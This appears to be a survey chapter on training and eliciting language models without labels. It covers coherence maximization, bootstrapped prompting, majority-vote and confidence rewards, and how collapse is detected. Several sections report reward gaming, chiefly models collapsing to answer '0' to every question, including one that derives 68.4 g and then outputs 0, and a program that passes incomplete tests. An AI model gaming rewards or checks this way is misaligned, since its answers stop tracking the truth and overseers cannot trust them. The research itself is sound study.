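The rule for maths answers excludes some inversions. If a problem has two different wrong answers, inverting the labels makes both True, which is a contradiction.

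The tie-breaker may become weaker as the number of labels grows. As an illustration that does not come from the paper, suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to labels having their usual meaning and 1% to their being inverted, and under either assumption gives the matching label a probability of 90%. After one inverted example, it gives the next inverted label a probability of 17%. This rises to 46% after two examples, 80% after three and 90% after ten, which is as high as the probability of a correct label after ten correct ones. In a long list, a fully inverted set would therefore have almost the same mutual predictability as the correct one, and the model's understanding would matter mainly at the beginning of the search.

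Real models seem more robust than this. In a test on TruthfulQA with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately when the few labels used to start the search were all wrong. But in preliminary tests, starting with random labels for the whole dataset often left the search stuck.

### How well it worked

The next table compares the accuracy of Llama models trained on different labels. The supplied labels are correct, except on Alpaca, where they are individual people's judgements. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI.

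| Task | Supplied labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% | 68.0% |
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | not given | 79.7% |

In the last task, the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the man's. Wen and colleagues chose this task because models are much better at it than people. Five annotators labelled 100 test examples, with an estimated accuracy of 60%, and 48 training examples, with an accuracy of 53.8%. Their labels passed every logical consistency check, even though nearly half of the training labels were wrong.

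A larger-scale version of ICM helped train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. This version fine-tunes the model on most of the labelled data and uses it to relabel the rest. For each of 5,000 pairs of replies, it labelled which reply was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained the assistant to earn high scores.

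A separate reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The reward model was presumably trained on human labels too, so the comparison can't show whether ICM goes beyond human judgement.

The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two hard test sets it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other reward models scored close to chance.

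Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing. Labels that follow this simple rule would be consistent and probably easy to predict from each other, but nothing in the prompt or in the model's concept of a good poem leads the search to the rule.

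### A simpler method does nearly as well

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests which parts of ICM matter. The researchers first put examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of task it has and how to format its answer.

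They then tried bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's own answers as examples. The model first labels some claims without examples. Eight of those claims go into the prompt for the next batch, and 128 claims from that batch go into the final prompt. Combined with a step that removes contradictions, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap in fine-tuning. Bootstrapping never computes mutual predictability, although each new label depends on earlier ones. It also selects equal numbers of True and False examples, which works as a balance term and rules out a prompt in which every label is the same.

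Three of their findings weaken the results for ICM:

- On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the true labels. Answers to a question had to share a label exactly when their true labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong. If the model recognises one of them as wrong, the rule marks the others wrong too.
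- They could not reproduce the results on Alpaca or author's gender with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without labels, nobody would know when to stop.
- On author's gender, the model was already about 75% accurate without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper. That leaves much less for ICM to explain.

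The match with correct labels also depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points. The label-free methods improved less or, in most cases, not at all, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. They suggest that in large training runs the model learns something new that its own answers can't supply.

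### Coherent errors and random errors

A set of labels can be useful even if some of them are wrong, and it seems to matter how the errors fit together. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with these labels always did worse than prompts with ICM's.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) found the same for predicting the values of particular groups. On surveys from different countries, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with the groups' real majority answers. On questions about American politics, it scored 81.9% and 81.0%. With labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, it scored about eight points lower on both.

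ICM did not significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and accuracy fell for Brazil. One small model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM's examples than with none on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues found that, for groups the model knows little about, human labels helped most on the questions where ICM was least certain.

In these tests, the right answer is by definition what most of a group believes. A model that reproduces popular opinion should do well, so the results don't show that coherence can separate truth from a widely held mistake.

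### Three stress tests

The datasets described so far are mostly favourable to label-free methods. True and false answers are about equally common, every question has an answer, and no other property stands out more than the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues removed each of these advantages in turn. The evaluation covered five existing methods:

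- prompting with random labels
- bootstrapped prompting
- contrast-consistent search
- PCA on contrast pairs
- a probe trained on labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers.

The study tested bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. The study also left out every method that fine-tunes the model, so the results may not carry over to the version of ICM used to train the Claude assistant.

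The first challenge added a misleading feature to GSM8K problems, each of which came with one right and one wrong solution to choose between. In one version, the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in a random solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

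The same thing happened with features that occur naturally in text. LIAR is a collection of political statements, each labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated. When the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, every existing method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, the answers from bootstrapped prompting mostly matched whether it was. The other methods' answers matched whether the comment was toxic at least as closely as whether it was explicit.

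The second challenge was imbalanced training data. One dataset contained sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method had more than a 75% chance of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one. The probe trained on comparing numbers avoided the imbalance because it never used this data. It reached 87% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 67% with the smaller model.

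Imbalance was probably not the only difficulty. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, reports that results were already poor with balanced data, partly because of features such as length. The data were also irregular in that a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

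When every maths solution in the training data was right, contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as we would expect because both methods subtract average activations. But when every solution was wrong, they did as well as with balanced data or better, and the same reasoning doesn't explain that.

For the third challenge, the researchers used the larger Llama and mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no factual answer. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and scores near the middle to the opinions. To measure this, they calculated the share of the total variance in the scores that came from the maths, which is 50% if a method treats both kinds of claim alike. The share stayed below 60% for every method that used no labels for the task, including some that ranked a right maths solution above a wrong one more than 80% of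 the time.

Some methods had only learned to tell maths from politics, which reflects the artificial mixture of the two more than overconfidence. More worryingly, Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapped prompting came to label all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels are coherent because they follow a single rule, so the model can easily predict them.

### Two attempted remedies

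One remedy combined label-free training with labels from an easy task. The probe had to satisfy the contrast-consistent search objective on the hard questions and compare numbers correctly. The easy labels should exclude features such as political leaning, which have nothing to do with numbers.

The other remedy was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some would track the truth. The researchers used 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the current total on more than half the examples. In another, they combined the two remedies by giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task.

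Combining PCA directions avoided the political-leaning error on LIAR, which no existing method did, but it didn't help with the online comments. Neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges. This is unsurprising for the version based on agreement, because if most probes respond to the same misleading feature, their total will too.

### Coherence as a regulariser

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why these methods work. Their version of coherence is the joint probability of all the answers, on a logarithmic scale:

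$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 p\big(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}\big)$$

In this measure, each answer depends only on earlier answers, whereas ICM uses all the others. The measure therefore keeps the tie-breaker against inverted labels. In the example with 99% and 1%, the right set is about 99 times as probable as the inverted set, however long the list.

Sauce choices can illustrate coherence. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The others never use it. Half of them choose mustard for burgers and, independently, half choose ketchup for fries. Then 35% of all people choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries, but only 17.5% choose both. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers because 30% choose it.

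A more probable set of answers also has a shorter description. An ideal code needs $-\chi$ bits for it, which is 1.7 for mayonnaise on both and 2.5 for mustard and ketchup. Coherence can therefore work as a regulariser, a preference for simpler solutions. Given $N$ labelled examples, the theory selects the set of answers that maximises

$$\text{accuracy on the labelled examples} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

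where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among regularisers based on description length, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring length with the probability distribution closest to the one that generates the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available.

The proof requires some labelled examples, but ICM and bootstrapping have none. For these methods, the paper conjectures that pretraining takes the place of the labels, and supports this with an informal argument. It also assumes that $\delta$ is extremely small and that the order of the answers doesn't affect their joint probability, which is only roughly true of language models.

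"Best" refers to the guaranteed minimum accuracy, which can be far below the real accuracy. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and, given the earlier answers, predicts each right answer with a probability of 0.9. The right answers take 152 bits to encode. With 1,000 labelled examples and a 5% chance of failure, a closely related guarantee in the paper gives a minimum accuracy of only 21%. Raising that minimum to 90% would take about 62,000 labelled examples. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a method with the best guarantee can still perform worse than others in practice, and they haven't compared coherence with other regularisers.

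In their experiments, a small Llama model repeatedly answered 100 maths problems, using its answers to some as examples for the others. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy at each run's best point averaged 45.9%, so further rounds can lower accuracy, but finding the best point requires labels.

In another experiment, which the paper describes as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones. An answer about photosynthesis eventually included "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more coherent in the sense of being more alike, but in a style nobody had asked for.

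### Do the stress tests contradict the theory?

The stress tests don't contradict the theorem, which concerns training with labels and doesn't imply that the most coherent answers are true. But they count against a stronger claim in the same paper. Qiu and colleagues argue that coherence won't settle on something consistent but false, such as a conspiracy theory, because the pretrained model already contains so much factual knowledge. Yet "the professor is right" and "liberal answers are correct" are consistent rules that a pretrained model can easily follow.

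Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that coherence can settle on a false set of answers if the truth is no more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. Being more coherent than average is necessary for the truth to be selected, but it is not sufficient. Suppose the model gives the true set of answers a probability of 20%, one false set 30%, and fifty other sets 1% each. The truth takes 2.3 bits to describe, much less than the average of 4.3. The false set takes only 1.7 bits, so maximising coherence selects it.

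Whether coherence can replace labels depends largely on whether the distribution a pretrained model approximates also generates right answers. The model approximates what people write, including mistakes many of them share. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a simple version of this by training small models on texts that solved the same maths problems both correctly and incorrectly. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions, compared with 50% if it had only matched the frequencies in the texts. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, errors that followed a learnable rule moved the correct share from 5 points above that baseline to 7 points below it.

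## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself usually makes it more accurate at first and less accurate later. In the worst cases, the model eventually gives the same answer to every question. Internal coherence maximization also relies on agreement, but it uses a search to propose labels and the model mostly to score them. A model rewarded for agreeing with itself is scored against its own answers, which training keeps changing, so its score can rise simply because those answers have changed.

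### The majority-vote reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a rule gives each answer a number called a reward, and training changes the weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. For maths problems, the rule usually compares the final answer with a known solution. A majority-vote reward needs no known solution. For each question $x$, the procedure samples several answers from the model, typically 8 to 64, and treats the most common final answer, $\hat a(x)$, as correct:

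$$r(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } y \text{ is } \hat a(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Most versions then subtract the average reward for that question. If 12 of 16 samples agree, those 12 each get 0.25 and the other 4 each get −0.75, so training makes the common answer more common. If all 16 agree, every sample gets zero and the question stops contributing to training.

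For questions with one right answer, agreement is a necessary constraint, because a model that always answers correctly always agrees with itself. But it is far from sufficient, because any function that gives one fixed answer to each question earns the full reward. With three questions, each answered by a whole number from 0 to 999, a billion functions earn the full reward, but only one answers all three correctly.

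### Three questions

Suppose 70%, 55% and 40% of a model's samples are correct on three questions, and the wrong samples for each question all share one wrong answer. With many samples, the vote picks the right answer to the first two questions and the wrong answer to the third. Training then moves each question towards its majority answer, which researchers call sharpening. The last two columns show a model that answers "0" to everything, assuming that 0 is never right:

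| Question | Accuracy before | Reward before | Accuracy after sharpening | Reward after sharpening | Accuracy of "0" | Reward of "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Second | 55% | 55% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Third | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mean | 55% | 62% | 67% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Sharpening raises mean accuracy from 55% to 67% but leaves the model permanently wrong on the third question, because once every sample gives the wrong answer, there are no right ones left to reward. Even before training, the reward is higher on the third question, where the model is mostly wrong, than on the second, where it is mostly right.

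A model that answers "0" to every question is a constant solution, like an image encoder that gives every picture the same embedding. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case as a way to exploit majority voting. Such a model earns the same reward as a perfect one, but training might never produce it, because an ordinary model rarely answers "0" to begin with.

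### Early gains and later collapse

Zuo and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without using their answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) recount in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the most common of 64 answers was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% after it. Even single answers were right more often after training than the most common answer had been before. Sharpening the model towards its initial most common answer to each question can't explain this, because it can at best match the accuracy of those answers.

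*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model for longer. Each step used 16 problems with 32 answers each, and the test problems came from other competitions. On two training sets, with 12,000 and 919 problems, the model's best accuracy matched that of a model trained with the right answers. On the third, a set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and reached about three quarters of the final accuracy of labelled training. On all three sets, the model's best accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training.

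On DAPO, the model's accuracy then collapsed while its reward suddenly jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text and then gave the same final answer to nearly every question. The model trained on 12,000 problems collapsed in a similar way after more than two passes through them.

A collapsed model can also write sensible text. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. One question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly derived 68.4 g in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. Another question asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction of $k$ times its speed. The model correctly derived $\tau_0/k$ but again answered 0.

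Both answers earned the full reward because every other sample also ended in 0. This happened at step 846, well past the 496 steps the paper reports for its experiments. In these two cases, the model could still solve the problem, but its final answer no longer depended on the solution. The vote counts only final answers, so it does nothing to keep them consistent with the solutions.

### Sharpening one question at a time

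He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formal account of sharpening. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training could fully optimise the reward for one fixed vote, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

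$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the wrong answer to the third question would rise from 60% to 80%, 92% and 97% in three such rounds. Real training takes only a small step in this direction before voting again. He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer still approaches one, provided that the majority never changes and its probability rises at every step. The proof needs slightly more than these two assumptions, because a probability can rise at every step and still level off below one.

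Many researchers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it may be too weak to prevent this. Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both gave it a weight of 0.001. At that weight, the formula multiplies the odds by $e^{1000}$, so even an answer that starts with a probability of one in a billion could become almost certain.

The theorem assumes that every question keeps its initial majority answer, so it doesn't describe the collapse to a single answer, where the model answers "0" to everything. Under that assumption, the three questions in the example could end with three different answers and an accuracy of 67%.

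He et al. also tested sharpening directly. They took 25 problems from MATH-500 and trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on each problem separately for 100 passes, rewarding low entropy, which means the model is more certain about its next words. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of an answer that was already right or already wrong.

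### Rewards for confidence

A reward for confidence doesn't require a vote, but it allows the same constant solution, because a model can be completely certain of a wrong answer. He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on DAPO and found that they failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short. If each word has a probability of 0.9, ten words have a joint probability of 35%, but a hundred words have only 0.003%.
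- Rewarding low average entropy, in either of two versions, led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict.
- Rewarding self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all next words as equally likely, caused a slower decline, similar to majority voting.

They varied four training settings, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rahman and colleagues had less success with self-certainty: training collapsed in all their tests, even with a maths-specialised model that kept improving under majority voting.

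### Why many questions are more dangerous than few

The number of training problems can determine whether training collapses. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Each run had the same number of steps, so it used each problem about once with the largest set and 600 times with the smallest.

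They suggest that a model trained on few problems memorises answers to those problems without changing much else. As evidence, they report that the model's outputs moved twice as far from those of the starting model with 512 problems as with 32. They also chose 32 problems on which the initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of the wrong answers, yet it didn't collapse, and its accuracy on other competition problems improved. This result counts against their broader claim that collapse comes from confidence in wrong answers.

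Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size without referring to right and wrong at all. The paper models $N$ questions with two possible answers each. The log-odds $z_i$ of the first answer to question $i$ is the sum of a part that belongs to that question and a part that all questions share, such as a general preference for one answer. The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared part affects each question. On average, training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-odds at the rate

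$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average of $F$ over all questions. For votes among three samples, $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first answer. The first term sharpens each question towards its own majority, and it gets weaker as $N$ grows because each question comes up less often. The second term moves all questions in the same direction, and its strength doesn't depend on $N$.

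Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 62% on half the questions and answer B a probability of 62% on the other half. The two halves push the shared part of the model in opposite directions with equal strength, 0.058. If chance then shifts all the answers slightly towards A, the probability of A rises to 65% on the first half and the probability of B falls to 60% on the second. The push towards A rises to 0.067 and the push towards B falls to 0.047, so all the answers move further towards A. Above 79% confidence, the effect reverses and a small shift corrects itself.

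The questions therefore keep their separate answers if each one passes 79% before the shared shift takes over. Having more questions slows the sharpening, which gives the shift more time. In Ding's simulations, the shift takes over when $\lambda^2 N \ln(0.096/F)$ exceeds about 2.6, where $F$ is the initial push. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, questions that start at 62% collapse together if there are more than about 500 of them, and the limit rises to about 4,500 for questions that start at 73%. Questions that start above 79% don't collapse, however many there are.

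In a small network, Ding prevented collapse entirely by removing the shared direction, and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse was also more common with larger training sets and with models that started out less certain. But forecasts from the network's initial state underestimated the risk and were no more accurate than predicting collapse every time. One reason is that learning also changes how strongly the questions affect each other, which the simple model treats as fixed.

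Ding's explanation fits the 32 wrongly answered problems better than that of He and colleagues, because in Ding's model a small set is safe whether its answers are right or wrong. The smaller change in outputs fits both explanations.

Less certain models also collapsed sooner in most of the comparisons by He and colleagues, who used the number of steps before collapse to measure how suitable a model is for further training. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training with right answers. The measurement itself requires right answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't, because they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones.

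### How a close vote settles a question

In the worked example, we assumed that the right answer always wins the vote on the second question, where 55% of samples are correct. With 16 samples and ties broken at random, the wrong answer wins about 35% of the time, and training then pushes the model toward it.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often such a question ends up with its second most likely answer. If the questions and answers don't influence each other, and the two leading answers start with a gap of $\zeta_0$ in log-odds, the probability is close to

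$$P\left(Y > \frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma \sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $Y$ follows the standard bell curve, $\eta$ is the size of a training step, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated noise in the votes. In one simulated case with ten options, the runner-up won 30% of the time. The formula gives about 15% for steps a quarter as large. If the second question had a 30% chance of ending up wrong, the expected mean accuracy after sharpening would be 57% instead of 67%, only two points above the 55% before training.

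In a real network, the answers influence each other. As the less likely answers lose probability, they pull down the two leading answers by different amounts. Two leaders with equal probabilities then no longer have equal chances of winning, so an answer can be slightly ahead and still be likely to lose. A formula that ignores this influence matched the results only when Hwang and colleagues assumed training steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones.

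Tests of the full theory used multiple-choice questions and three language models. The theory's predictions, made before training, were better than those of a standard statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. A question counted as locked once one answer reached 95%. In the sets where training continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the locked one in any of 1,792 cases.

This is compatible with the collapse on DAPO, where the model replaced its separate answers with a single one. At most 64 questions shared the same weights in these experiments, and under Ding's theory, a small set of questions should lock into separate answers.

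### How wrong votes can still teach something

Sharpening and lock-in describe how a wrong vote harms the model's answer to the same question. Wilson and colleagues studied how it affects the answers to all the other questions. Each training step adds up the weight changes from a whole batch of questions, and the model uses the same weights to answer all of them. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

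One experiment used answers sampled from five models with up to 8 billion parameters to compare the change in weights that majority voting would produce with the change that right answers would produce. After correction for sampling noise, the two changes pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, for every model. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the useful ones, but the overall change in weights still increased the expected accuracy on 82% of them.

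Unrelated errors partly cancel because they point in different directions. When a batch becomes four times as large, their total only doubles, while the part shared by the correct votes quadruples. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by flipping rewards. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the useful direction unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule, so that long correct answers lost their reward and short incorrect ones gained it, destroyed that direction.

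This explains how training can do better than the initial majority. It also fits a result from He and colleagues. They trained the small model, one problem at a time, on six problems where the best-rewarded answer was mostly wrong. The model then went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on.

Wilson and colleagues find that a large number of questions in each batch helps. Unrelated errors then average out. Ding and He and colleagues find that a large number in the whole training set hurts. This slows the sharpening of each question and leaves more time for a shared bias to grow. A bias towards "0" doesn't average out even in a large batch, because it points the same way for every question.

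Wilson and colleagues may also have measured too early to show this. They report how closely the errors align at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, but collapse on DAPO took hundreds of steps. They say that the match is local, and their model trained with correct answers still finished ahead. A good starting direction is not enough. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started with as good a direction as the other models, but it got worse at maths under majority voting in tests by Rahman and colleagues.

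### Remedies that use only the model's own answers

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, argue that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more easily models can exploit it. The measured effects of the remedies mostly agree with this.

CoVo, a method from Zhang and colleagues, rewards consistent reasoning instead of only a common final answer. It cuts each solution into steps and checks after each step to which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. A solution scores well if its own answer becomes the most likely one early and remains so. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, CoVo reached 68.2% on MATH-500, compared with 67.8% for majority voting (two fewer problems out of 500) and 67.4% for a standard method trained with correct answers.

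CoVo may catch a model that reasons its way to 68.4 g and then answers 0 if some samples still give another answer. But it compares each answer only with the other sampled answers. If every sample ends in 0, there is no other answer to compare it with, and the formula rates every solution as perfectly consistent. A separate bonus for surprising steps encourages variety, but it doesn't test whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

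*From the Inside Out*, by Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), describes a method that gives confident samples more weight in the vote and reduces the influence of questions on which the samples hardly differ. Averaged over three sets of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.2% before training, 51.6% with majority voting and at most 53.8% with this method. Training on the right answers gave 78.7%, so the method closed at best about 8% of the gap between majority voting and training with labels. The comparison is harsh on the method because all the training used the test questions, so the labelled model could memorise their answers.

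Ding tried a bonus for using all answers equally often across a batch, the same idea as the spread and balance terms in image learning. The bonus stopped the network from giving every question the same answer, but the network then collapsed along another shared direction unrelated to the task and still lost accuracy.

Training only on small sets of problems avoids collapse without outside information. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of one competition, accuracy rose and stayed up on those problems and on problems from another competition. This method is useful for adapting a model to a particular test, but it gives up the main attraction of training without labels, that unlabelled questions are plentiful.

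### Remedies that bring in outside information

Shafayat and colleagues recommend checking accuracy on a small labelled set and stopping training when it peaks. This keeps the early gains, but it can't improve the model beyond that peak, and it requires reliable labels for at least some questions.

Rahman and colleagues added the outside information before reinforcement learning started. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B on worked solutions to 43,500 maths problems, and the model then improved when trained with majority voting. It did not improve in this way when the intermediate reasoning was removed from the solutions. The gains were largest when the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. The researchers had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so their method still uses labels, but at an earlier stage.

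Some tasks provide their own check because their solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 7 and 8 to make 29 (3 × 7 + 8). Finding the combination takes searching, but anyone can verify it with a little arithmetic. The rules are also sufficient, since every expression that uses the numbers correctly and equals the target is a right answer. A model that always answers "0" would fail the check.

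He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown problems, using each model to judge whether its own solutions were correct. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the model found wrong answers that it judged correct. The judgements then became more accurate again, and the true accuracy of the solutions kept rising. Both models did much better with self-verification than with an entropy reward, but the study did not compare self-verification with majority voting.

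Self-verification is only partly external, because the arithmetic has a fixed right answer but the model itself is the judge. Its success also depended on how well the model followed instructions. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions rose from above 60% to above 80% with either of two prompts for the judge. The version without that training succeeded with only one of the prompts.

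A calculator, a program's tests or a proof checker can completely replace the model's own judgment. He et al. argue that such checks stay equally reliable as models improve. The checking itself does, but a more capable model may also be better at finding outputs that pass an incomplete check. GenProg found such an output for a sorting program whose tests checked only whether the results were in order.

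## How can a false solution be detected when labels are missing?

Without labels, the most useful warning of a false solution is disagreement between networks that satisfy the same constraints. If two such networks answer the same input differently, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Networks can also agree on a false answer. A few trusted labels help with both problems, if people can supply them.

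A validation curve, which tracks the loss on data held back from training, does not help detect a false solution when labels are missing. In supervised training, it reveals overfitting because the network has never seen the held-back labels. With a constraint loss, the held-back data have no labels either. A network that misreads 2, 3 and 4 in MNIST-Half gets the same four sums right on new images, so its validation curve looks just like that of a correct network.

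### Comparing repeated runs

The simplest test is to train the same network several times with different random seeds, which set things such as the starting weights and the order of the training data, and compare the outputs. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a network 20 times to judge whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, were different. All 20 runs solved the task, but 11 read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

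Comparing training runs can reveal a swap without labels, because a swapped run and a correct one disagree on almost every image. If each run has a 55% chance of ending in the swap, two runs will disagree about half the time, and five runs will include a disagreement 93% of the time.

The comparison should ignore only harmless differences. A fixed offset between two pillow trackers is harmless, so we would first subtract each tracker's average height from its outputs. For the walking man, we could not also rescale the outputs by a factor that could be negative, because a mirrored output would then look the same as a correct one.

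### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The method comes from work on networks trained with labels. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Let $\beta$ be the number of people each infected person infects per day at the start, and $D$ the number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate

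$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

The early case counts determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. For example, $\beta = 1.3$ with $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 10$ both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But 3% of the population is infected at the peak of the epidemic with the first pair of values, and 40% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

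In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained with different random seeds but were otherwise identical. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

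Similar differences appeared in other fields. Two networks for detecting diabetic eye disease had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type. In another test, 100 versions of the language model BERT identified whom a pronoun referred to with accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and real employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

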